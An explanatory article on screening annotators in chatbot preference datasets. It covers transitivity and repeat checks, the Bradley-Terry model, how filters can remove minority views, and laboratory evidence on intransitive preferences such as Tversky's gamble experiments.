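# Excluding inconsistent annotators from preference data: transitivity checks and minority preferences

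## Preference data and the checks applied to annotators

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a question and two candidate answers and picks one. Thousands of these picks form a preference dataset, which the companies then use to train the chatbot further. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

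Some annotators contradict themselves. They prefer answer A to B, B to C, and then C to A, or they choose differently when shown the same pair twice. Carelessness produces such contradictions, as does near-indifference between the answers, and a real preference can too if the annotator weighs different qualities in different comparisons. The people who collect the data may take contradictions as a sign of careless work and discard the annotator's judgements. Whether this improves the dataset depends on what caused the contradictions.

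### From choices to scores

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small collection of this kind. Eighty-seven people from Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, judged answers to questions they had earlier put to ChatGPT. They compared two answers side by side, one written with access to stored facts about the person and one without, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Larger collections work in much the same way. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one from the chip maker NVIDIA, with 40,476 pairs of answers, more than 6,400 annotators and three to five judgements per pair.

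No developer can ask a person about every answer that a chatbot writes during training. A reward model stands in for the people. It is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the numbers predict the annotators' choices. The usual bridge between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

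Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between them. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

For each judgement, the reward model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

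If 70 annotators pick A and 30 pick B, the total penalty is lowest when the scores differ by the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. This gap is the same whether 30 people firmly want B or all 100 are wavering and lean slightly towards A. The last stage of training then tunes the chatbot to write answers with high scores, so it moves towards answers like A for everybody.

### Transitivity

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. An annotator might compare three chatbot answers to the question of how to ask a landlord to repair the heating. Answer A is a short message, ready to send. Answer B is longer and explains the tenant's legal position. Answer C opens with sympathy and gives looser advice. She picks A over B because it is quicker to use, B over C because it contains more, and C over A because A feels curt. Her choices run in a circle,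 which is called a cyclic triad.

Each of these choices has a reason, but the criterion changed between them. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, gives a similar case, in which an annotator judges two pairs of sentences by their grammar and the last pair by its fluency. He concludes that a transitivity check suits a fixed, narrow criterion and is less appropriate for overall quality. That makes the check less suited to chatbot data, where annotators often report an overall preference.

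A reward model cannot represent a cyclic triad, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model gives each answer a single score, and A cannot score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best Bradley-Terry fit to one cyclic triad alone gives all three answers equal scores, the same result as for three answers that nobody could tell apart.

The transitivity satisfaction rate (TSR) measures an annotator's consistency as the share of their triads that are not cyclic. Chen, Chang and colleagues introduced it in *Quadrant of Euphoria* for a website where members of the public compared audio and video clips. In their own studies, they paid only for results with a TSR of at least 0.8.

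### Self-consistency and agreement

TSR measures self-consistency, which is how well an annotator's judgements fit with each other, whereas agreement is how well they match other people's. People often confuse the two, and a made-up example shows how much they can differ.

Suppose annotators compare five answers, A to E, which form ten pairs and ten triads. Most annotators rank them in alphabetical order, with A best. Ines has the opposite ranking and follows it on every pair. Ruth agrees with the majority on every pair except one, where she picks E over A.

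| Annotator | Pairs on which she matches the majority | Cyclic triads | TSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Ruth | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.7 |

Ruth's one inconsistent choice, E over A, creates three cycles because she ranks B, C and D between A and E. For example, she prefers A to B, B to E, and E to A, and the same happens with C or D in place of B. A TSR cut-off of 0.8 would remove Ruth, who nearly always agrees with the majority, and keep Ines, who never does. A filter based on agreement with the majority would remove Ines and keep Ruth.

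In *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues divide by the number of triplets to which the transitivity rule "may apply". This may mean every chain of two choices, X over Y and Y over Z, that should lead to X over Z. A transitive triad contains one such chain, which passes, while a cyclic triad contains three, which all fail. Counted this way, Ruth passes 7 of 16 chains and scores 0.44 for the same ten judgements. Wu and colleagues found that untrustworthy results clustered around 0.4 to 0.5, which fits the chain count better, since a guesser passes about half the chains but three quarters of the triads. The same threshold can therefore be much stricter in a study that counts chains than in one that counts triads.

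In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) sort items into a two-by-two grid by whether annotators agree with each other and whether they give the same answer when an item is repeated. If annotators are self-consistent but disagree with each other, the researchers interpret this as a sign of varied and possibly equally valid points of view. If annotators are inconsistent and also disagree with each other, the item is probably ambiguous or the work poor. The researchers expected few items on which annotators agree with each other but not with themselves, and 9% of their items were in this category. The grid is a sensible first guess, but its diagnoses remain unproven. When trained researchers labelled the same items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels were not significantly related to the items' positions in the grid.

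### The checks in use

Annotation teams draw on several checks, often in combination.

| Check | What it compares | With what | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | One choice | The same person's choices on the two linked pairs | All three pairs among three answers, judged by one person |
| Repeat check | One judgement | The same person's earlier judgement of the same item | Repeated items |
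| Attention question | One response | A correct response fixed in advance | Planted questions |
| Agreement with other annotators | One judgement | Other people's judgements of the same item | Several annotators per item |
| Agreement with researchers | One judgement | The research team's own judgement | Items that the researchers also judged |
| Answering time | Seconds spent | A minimum or typical time | Timestamps |

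Only the transitivity and repeat checks test self-consistency. Amidei argues that checking transitivity takes less work because it needs no second round of annotation, which also spares annotators some boredom and fatigue. Unlike a transitivity check, a repeat check works on ratings as well as comparisons, as long as enough time passes for annotators to forget their earlier answers.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the participants rejudged 75 pairs after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs they had first marked "much better" and 59% for those marked "slightly better", not far above chance. This pattern seems to reflect near-indifference more than carelessness, and the researchers accordingly left the weak preferences out when they built and tested their reward model, which reduced the data to 291 pairs.

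Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 annotators to label 200 short texts, for instance as offensive or not, and to label them again two weeks later. The annotators matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time and each other's 67% of the time. The texts were hard ones, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. But every annotator's self-consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so removing a few unreliable people would not have solved the problem.

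*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete answer pairs and other abnormal behaviour. Attention questions seem to be the safest filter because anyone who has read the task should get them right, but that depends on where the right answers come from. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) asked online workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query, and banned workers whose accuracy on test questions fell below 0.7. The answers to the test questions came from trained assessors' relevance ratings, so a worker with an unusual but consistent idea of relevance could fail while paying full attention.

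Measuring annotators' agreement with researchers has a related weakness, because researchers do not fully agree among themselves. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with researchers when it hired annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a separate group hired without the screening test.

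Answering time is easy to record, but a cheating annotator who knows about a minimum time can pass the check by waiting. Wu and colleagues flagged sessions in which the last two judgements took less than about five seconds, and used the flag only to help choose a TSR threshold.

Teams rely most on checking whether annotators agree with one another. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that agreement does not prove validity, because annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way, and that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preference tasks.

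Self-consistency does not prove validity either. Chen and colleagues concede that a person who consistently makes the wrong choice will get a high TSR. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a subtler case in which an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean emotionally supportive. This annotator has real, stable preferences and passes every consistency check, but answers a different question from the one the researchers intended.

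### Datasets that cannot support an individual check

A transitivity check requires one person to judge all three pairs among three answers, and many preference datasets contain no such case. HelpSteer3-Preference has only two answers per prompt. The InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, but pairs taken from a single ranking are always transitive. Every annotator's TSR within a ranking is therefore 1, even if they ranked the answers carelessly.

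When comparisons are split among a crowd, each worker typically does only a small fraction of them and is very unlikely to judge a whole triad, as Hui and Berberich point out. They therefore tested transitivity on majority votes. It held for 96% of triads when workers had to choose a winner, and for 75% when they could also declare a tie. These figures don't measure any individual worker's consistency, because majority votes can form a cycle even when every worker is consistent.

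Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets also rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms for their analysis because both contain similar prompts rated by one person. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

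HelpSteer3-Preference filters its annotations by agreement. Annotators score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the three scores that lie closest together, averages them and rounds the result. It drops the pair if even those three differ by more than 2 points, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important.

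Suppose five people give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +2. The filter keeps the first three scores and drops the two that favor the second answer, so the dataset records −2, a clear preference for the first answer. The average of all five would round to 0, and the team does not train on pairs with a score of 0.

Filtering of this kind also inflates the agreement figures. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which they attribute partly to the filtering. They list 0.88 for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier set that went through the same filter. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. The 0.88 and 0.39 figures may cover different pairs, so the filter may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a substantial part.

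### Keeping noise or discarding a view

Screening can fail by leaving noise in or by taking a real view out. Suppose one annotator in five clicks at random and 90% of the attentive annotators prefer A to B. The recorded split becomes 82 to 18, and the gap in scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, though A still scores higher. Noisy judgements can even be useful. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, low-confidence comparisons helped the reward model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Habitual spam, such as always picking the longer answer, is worse than random spam because it pushes the scores in one direction. With few judgements per pair, there may be no other annotators to outvote it.

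If the 30 in the 70 to 30 split firmly want B and a filter removes 20 of them, the split becomes 70 to 10, and the gap in scores grows from 0.85 to 1.95. More data will not fix this, because the filter will keep removing the same kind of annotator. A filter on agreement targets these annotators directly, because it detects people who are outvoted. A self-consistency check removes them disproportionately only if they contradict themselves more often than other annotators do, which is an empirical question.

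Stable differences between annotators are not rare. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which disagreement came mainly from lasting tendencies of individual annotators and from pairs who reliably sided with or against each other, rather than from random noise around one shared answer.

Losing a view matters most when the chatbot will serve the people who hold it. Under ordinary instructions, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the answer that drew on their personal history in 38.7% of comparisons and the one that ignored it in 41.9%. Neither preference is an error, but if screening happened to remove the annotators who dislike personalised answers, the reward model would score such answers higher and the chatbot would give them to everyone. The developers would have trouble noticing, because a test set screened the same way would lack the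 same people.

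## What a failed transitivity check can and cannot show, mathematically

We can calculate how often careless and careful annotators produce cyclic triads, and how much removing some annotators changes a result. But we need surveys and experiments to find out whether people with minority views fail transitivity checks more often than others.

### Counting cyclic triads from wins

Six answers form 15 pairs and 20 triads, and checking the triads one by one is slow. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith began counting cyclic triads in this kind of data, using only the number of comparisons each answer had won. Harris and McShane (2024), in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads*, give the formula as:

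d = C(n,3) − Σ C(aᵢ,2)

Here d is the number of cyclic triads, n is the number of answers, and aᵢ is the number of comparisons that answer i wins. The number of triads is C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, and C(a,2) = a(a − 1)/2.

The formula works because a transitive triad contains exactly one answer that beats the other two, while a cyclic triad contains none. An answer with *a* wins beats both others in C(*a*,2) triads. Summing this over all answers counts each transitive triad once, and the remaining triads are cyclic.

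Suppose an annotator ranks six answers from A (best) to F (worst) and follows the ranking on every pair except one, where she picks F over A. The answers then have 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The terms are 6, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 16, so 4 of the 20 triads are cyclic and her TSR is 0.8.

As with Ruth, a single choice causes all the cycles. If this annotator had picked B over A, her choices would follow the ranking B, A, C, D, E, F and contain no cycles. *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* (1961) criticises counting triads, for which Kendall and Babington Smith had given only reasons of simplicity and convenience. The alternative is to count the fewest choices one would have to reverse to obtain a ranking. By that measure, she made one error in 15 choices.

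Kendall and Babington Smith also proposed a coefficient of consistence, which compares d with the largest number of cyclic triads possible:

ζ = 1 − d/d_max, where d_max = (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n

For six answers, d_max is 8, so four cyclic triads give a coefficient of 0.5. The same judgments give a higher TSR, 0.8, but TSR cannot fall below 0.6 with six answers. This floor rises towards 0.75 as the number of answers grows.

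### How often slips produce a cycle

Suppose an annotator really ranks A above B above C, but slips on each pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs. There are two ways for her choices to run in a circle. She can slip only on A and C, which has probability (1 − e)²e. Or she can slip on the other two pairs and get A and C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together:

P(cyclic) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

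An annotator who slips on 10% of pairs produces a cycle in 9% of triads. The rate peaks at only 25%, when she is guessing (e = 0.5), so random answering averages a TSR of 0.75.

A cut-off of 0.8 allows cycles in 20% of triads, which corresponds to an e of about 0.28, so someone who gets a quarter of the pairs wrong will still pass on average. The formula gives the same cycle rate for e and 1 − e, so someone who picks the worse answer nine times out of ten produces cycles in 9% of triads, the same as someone who picks it one time in ten.

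Under the same assumptions, an annotator contradicts herself in a repeat check if she slips on exactly one of the two occasions. This has probability 2e(1 − e), twice the probability of a cyclic triad. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer again 68% of the time. If they slipped equally often on every pair, e was 0.2, and a transitivity check would have given them an average TSR of 0.84.

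### How many random annotators pass

Annotators who click at random average 0.75, close to the usual cut-off of 0.8, so many of them pass by chance. Six answers form 15 pairs, which can be judged in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, all equally likely for someone who clicks at random. The formulas in Harris and McShane give the number of these patterns that contain each possible number of cyclic triads.

| Cyclic triads | TSR | Coefficient of consistence | Answer patterns | Share with this TSR or higher |
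|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 720 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 960 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.750 | 2,240 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.625 | 2,880 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 6,240 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 3,648 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 8,640 | 77% |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.125 | 4,800 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.000 | 2,640 | 100% |

A cut-off of 0.8 admits 13,040 of the 32,768 patterns, or about 40%. A cut-off of 0.9 would admit 12%, but it would also reject an annotator whose only mistake was to reverse the best and worst answers. With seven answers, only 29% of random annotators reach 0.8, and with twenty almost none do, but twenty answers to one question require 190 comparisons.

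Chatbot data would more plausibly contain separate triads, each from a different question. An annotator who clicks at random through 20 separate triads (60 comparisons) reaches 0.8 about 41% of the time. With 100 triads, this still happens about 15% of the time.

Amidei calls his transitivity measure (TSR) unsuitable for forced choices because random answers would score 0.75, which he considers too high a baseline. He prefers to let annotators declare ties. A triad can then be answered in 27 ways, 13 of them transitive, which lowers the chance score to 0.48. He also corrects for chance with a kappa. A TSR of 0.8 becomes a kappa of 0.62 if ties are allowed and only 0.2 if they are not.

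A failed check is weaker evidence that an annotator is careless when careless annotators are rare. Suppose one annotator in ten clicks at random and the other nine make mistakes on 10% of pairs. If an annotator from this group produces a cyclic triad, the chance that they are a random clicker rises from 10% to only 24%, because careful annotators are so much more numerous. Testing each annotator on twenty separate triads and removing those with fewer than 80% transitive works better. This removes 59% of the random clickers and 3% of the careful annotators, but about three in ten of the people removed are still careful.

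### Careless annotators who pass

Some careless annotators produce no cycles. Someone who always picks the longer answer has a TSR of 1, because length puts any set of answers in order, and also passes every repeat check. Any other rule that gives each answer a fixed number, such as counting bullet points, also gives a TSR of 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), reports that annotators favour longer answers even at equal quality, so always picking the longer one exaggerates a common tendency.

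If an annotator always clicks the left-hand answer, the layout determines whether they pass a transitivity check. Their choices are transitive if the screen shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C and A to the left of C. If C is to the left of A in the last comparison, the choices form a cycle. With a random layout, this annotator produces cycles in 25% of triads, the same rate as someone guessing. A repeat check, which shows the same pair twice, always catches them if the two answers swap sides and never does otherwise.

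### Careful annotators who fail

So far e has been the same for every pair, but people slip more often when two answers are close. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* mentions a hypothesis from earlier research that cycles tend to occur when differences are small. The Bradley-Terry model quantifies this effect. The table assumes that B's score is midway between those of A and C and that the annotator reads everything with full attention.

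| Score gap between A and B, and between B and C | Chance of picking A over B | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 3% |

The same annotator would average a TSR of 0.97 on clearly different answers and 0.76 on nearly equal ones. A score of 0.76 is almost indistinguishable from random clicking, and adding more triads won't help much if the answers in all of them are this close. A TSR therefore depends on the answers as much as on the annotator. If one annotator receives three drafts from the same chatbot, and another receives a good answer, a mediocre one and a bad one, the difference between their scores is weak evidence of who was paying attention.

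A low rate of cycles does not prove that a person has a stable ranking and makes occasional mistakes, either. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) reach this conclusion in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* by studying decision-makers who have no fixed ranking. In one of their models, the person draws a new random value for each item at every comparison and picks the item with the higher value. Cycles then occur at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. In another, the person has several rankings in mind and picks one at random for each comparison, which raises the limit to 1/3.

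### Stable cycles from several criteria

An annotator can also produce cycles by carefully applying the same method each time. Take the three answers about the broken heating again: the short message (A), the legal explanation (B) and the sympathetic reply (C). Suppose an annotator judges them by three criteria and always picks the answer that wins on at least two.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
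|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to use | A | B | C |
| Legal content | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

Suppose an annotator compares responses on speed, warmth and legal content, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. A beats B on speed and warmth, B beats C on speed and legal content, and C beats A on legal content and warmth. She will give these three judgements every time, so she passes a repeat check but fails a transitivity check on this triad.

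The mathematician Kenneth May made the general argument in 1954. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, set out a theory that predicts circular preferences when people choose by many criteria. He concluded that in many economic situations no single scale of value can represent a person's preferences, even approximately. Whether real people have stable cycles is a question for laboratory experiments. (If the three rows of the table were three people voting, the result would be a pooled cycle, although each person would have a TSR of 1.)

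The example depends on her counting criteria. If she instead scored each answer on speed, legal content and warmth and added up the scores, the totals would rank the answers and there would be no cycle. If she picked one of the three criteria at random for each comparison, she would produce a cycle a third of the time, which is the upper limit in Rubinstein and Segal's second model.

One way to recognise a real cycle is to show the annotator the same three pairs several times, far enough apart for her to forget her answers. If she has one ranking and makes independent slips, she will produce a cycle at most a quarter of the time. If she switches randomly between rankings, she will produce one at most a third of the time. Neither explanation is plausible if she gives the same cycle in eight rounds out of ten.

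Stable cycles of this kind would rarely cause an annotator to fail the whole check. If the three criteria are unrelated and each ranks the answers in random order, only 12 of the 216 combinations of orders (1 in 18) produce a cycle, which gives an average TSR of 0.94. She is at risk of failing mainly when the answers trade one quality off against another, as they do here.

### Noise left in and people taken out

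Suppose a share p of annotators prefers A to B, but each of them records the wrong choice with probability e. The recorded share for A is then:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If noise flips each choice with probability e, it multiplies the expected share's distance from one half by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.1, a share of 60% becomes 58%. The expected majority stays the same as long as e is below one half.

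A small sample can still produce the wrong majority. With three annotators per pair and 60% of people preferring A, the majority vote goes to A 65% of the time without noise and 62% of the time with noise at e = 0.1. Collecting more judgements can solve this problem. Near an even split, this level of noise means collecting about 1.6 times as many judgements for the same precision.

Selective removal works differently. Suppose two groups of annotators differ both in how often they pass the check and in what they prefer.

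| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators before the check | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Pass rate | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Share of the group that favours A | 57% | 20% | 49.6% before, 51.0% after |
| Share of annotators after the check | 83.7% | 16.3% | 100% |

Before the check, support for A is 0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 20% = 49.6%, so B wins narrowly. Of every 100 annotators, 72 from the larger group and 14 from the smaller one remain after the check, and support for A rises to (72 × 57% + 14 × 20%)/86 = 51.0%. A now wins even though no annotator's preference changed, and collecting more data would not correct this.

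The shift is small here, at 1.4 percentage points, and it reverses the result because the groups together were almost evenly split. In general, if passing has nothing to do with preference inside each group:

shift = s(1 − s) × (difference in pass rates) × (difference in support) / (overall pass rate)

where s is the smaller group's share. If the groups pass equally often, or have the same preferences, there is no shift at all. If the smaller group's pass rate were 45% instead of 70%, support for A would rise to 52.9%. So a transitivity filter is unlikely to overturn a large majority, but it can decide close questions, and with a very uneven pass rate it can decide some that were not so close.

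Leaving careless annotators in can also reverse a result if they share a habit. Suppose 55% of attentive annotators prefer A, B is longer, and one annotator in ten always picks the longer answer. Support for A falls to 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%. A transitivity check keeps everyone who goes by length, so if it removes 14% of the others regardless of their preference, support for A drops further, to 48.7%. A team needs another check to catch such habits, for instance a planted pair in which the longer answer is plainly wrong.

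### What pairwise choices cannot identify

In general, a team cannot avoid the problem by working out which kinds of annotators the data contains, because the usual data is not enough to determine this. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a very short example. Raheja and Pochhi credit the result to Qin and colleagues, but the paper they list is this one.

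The proof describes each answer by a list of features, such as relevance and style, and each annotator by a list of weights. An answer's score for an annotator is the weighted sum of its features, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns differences in score into probabilities of choosing one answer over another. Suppose half of all annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first half picks answer A over answer B with probability 80%, the second half does so with probability 20%, and the overall rate is 50%. The overall rate is 50% on every other pair too, so this population produces the same data as one in which nobody has any preference.

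The result assumes that each annotator makes a single two-way choice and that nothing else is known about them. It holds even with infinitely many annotators, so collecting more data this way doesn't help. Pairwise data still show the overall rate at which people choose A over B, but not the mixture of people who produced it.

Chidambaram and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to collect enough varied pairs from each annotator to estimate that person's own weights. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which is very large for a realistic reward model. The other is to have each annotator choose the best of three answers. Suppose the answers range from very blunt to very gentle, with scores of −2, 0 and 2 for half the annotators and the reverse for the rest. The two extremes will each get about 44% of the choices and the middle one about 12%, whereas each would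 get a third if the annotators had no preference.

Many pairs per annotator would also work, so Raheja and Pochhi go too far in calling rankings of three or more answers necessary. The benefit of three-way choices may also be modest in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made one choice. They then trained models to discover these types. For the two opposed types, the models predicted preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy after two-way choices and 58% after three-way choices. Models that were told each user's type reached 76% and 77%.

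The three-way solution also depends on the assumed formula for scores. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) allowed any distribution of rankings and did not describe the options by features. They found that choices from varying sets of options narrow down that distribution but do not determine it. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, is more optimistic, but she assumes that only a few preferences lie behind the choices. She looks for the smallest number of preferences that leaves the fewest choices unexplained.

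Strength of preference gets lost as well. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that nobody can learn the average score across people from anonymous choices. Suppose 70% of annotators score A one point above B and 30% score it three points below. On average A is 0.2 points worse, but under the Bradley-Terry model it gets 52.6% of the choices. A reward model fitted to those choices would put A 0.1 points ahead. Filtering out some of the 30% would increase this error, and nobody could detect it from the remaining choices.

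### What repeated questions add

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what additional data would separate the causes of disagreement. They consider a pair on which the choices split evenly. Everyone may be wavering, half may firmly want A and half B, or everyone may consider the answers equal and pick one because the form requires it. Anonymous forced choices look identical in all three cases. Any test that relies on such choices to tell two of these cases apart is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two.

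Letting annotators abstain or declare a tie reveals how many have no preference. Asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts, and Saravanan and colleagues show that a simple subtraction is enough:

lasting disagreement = (rate at which two different people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with themselves)

Their own measure is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves on a repeat. If a pair splits 70 to 30, two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time, whatever the cause. If everyone's preference is firm, nobody changes their answer on a repeat, and the difference is 42 points. If all 100 people waver, each choosing A 70% of the time, each also contradicts themselves 42% of the time, and the difference is zero.

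In *Consistency is Key*, annotators disagreed with each other on 33% of labels and with their own earlier labels on 26%. If the subtraction also works for that task, 7 of the 33 percentage points were lasting disagreement between annotators, and the other 26 came from annotators being inconsistent with themselves. That much inconsistency fits the researchers' choice of hard texts.

The subtraction assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their stable preference. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer will make disagreement look more lasting than it is. So will annotators with a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer answer, because they answer consistently while disagreeing with others. Saravanan and colleagues therefore do not claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values worth preserving.

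The method was tested only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary choices per pair and up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with the option to abstain. With ordinary choices alone, it did little better than chance at telling whether to treat disagreement as noise, adapt to different users or ask more questions. When the repeats and the answers with the option to abstain were added, it reliably chose correctly among the three. The formal guarantee requires far more data, about 9,000 repeats for 95% certainty about a single pair when differences are as large as those in the simulation. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five judgements per pair, so a team could realistically estimate lasting disagreement only across many pairs at once. That would show how much of it the dataset contains, but not which pairs it affects.

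## Laboratory experiments on whether people's preferences are really intransitive

Since the 1960s, psychologists have given the same people the same choices many times to find out whether anyone has a stable circular preference. If some people do, some annotators who fail a transitivity check are accurately reporting what they prefer. Most experiments use gambles, because an experimenter can set a gamble's prize and odds exactly and pay people according to what they choose.

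### Tversky's gambles

Later work keeps returning to an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he offered students pairs of the following gambles, which pay either the prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
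| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had a card that showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles such as a and b looked almost alike, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The difference in the chance of winning between a and e was plain, so he expected the same people to choose e. Someone who does both prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

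Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

People did not choose the same way every time, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person picked it in more than half of the trials. Weak stochastic transitivity is the matching version of transitivity: if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should choose A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated this condition, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and by his statistical test the violation was significant for five of them. The first participant chose as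 follows:

| | Over b | Over c | Over d | Over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| Chose b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| Chose c | | | 80% | 60% |
| Chose d | | | | 85% |

On all ten pairs, this person's majority choice was the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differed by more than 2/24, and the gamble with the larger prize otherwise. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Anyone who always followed it would pass every repeat check, but five of their ten triads would be cyclic, the most possible with five items. Their TSR would be 0.5, well below the average of 0.75 for someone clicking at random.

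In an interview afterwards, another participant described much the same rule. He said he chose the higher prize when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to circular choices, he thought not, but was unsure.

The cycles depended on how far apart Tversky set the gambles' odds and prizes. He gave 36 other students a short test for the same pattern. With the original gambles, 13 of them showed it, compared with 6 when he doubled the gaps between the odds and 8 when he shrank the gaps between the prizes.

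A second experiment is closer to what annotators do. Students chose between fictional college applicants, each with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. After a first session, Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and used their answers to build new profiles, spaced so that small differences in ability would fall below each person's threshold. The 15 students then judged every pair three times. On average, 31% of the triads in each student's majority choices were cyclic, and a TSR cut-off of 0.8 would have removed 11 of the 15.

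None of these students had noticed the cycles, and a few flatly denied them until they saw the record. One said he must have made a mistake, but after the rule was explained, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

Tversky picked people and options likely to produce cycles, because he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur at all. His figures therefore don't measure how common cycles are.

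### Moving between rankings

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) disputes that he found intransitive preferences. In its example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop (C) two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, which gives the ranking A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Each of her choices follows a transitive ranking, and the cycle appears only when the student pools her choices across days, even though they all come from one person.

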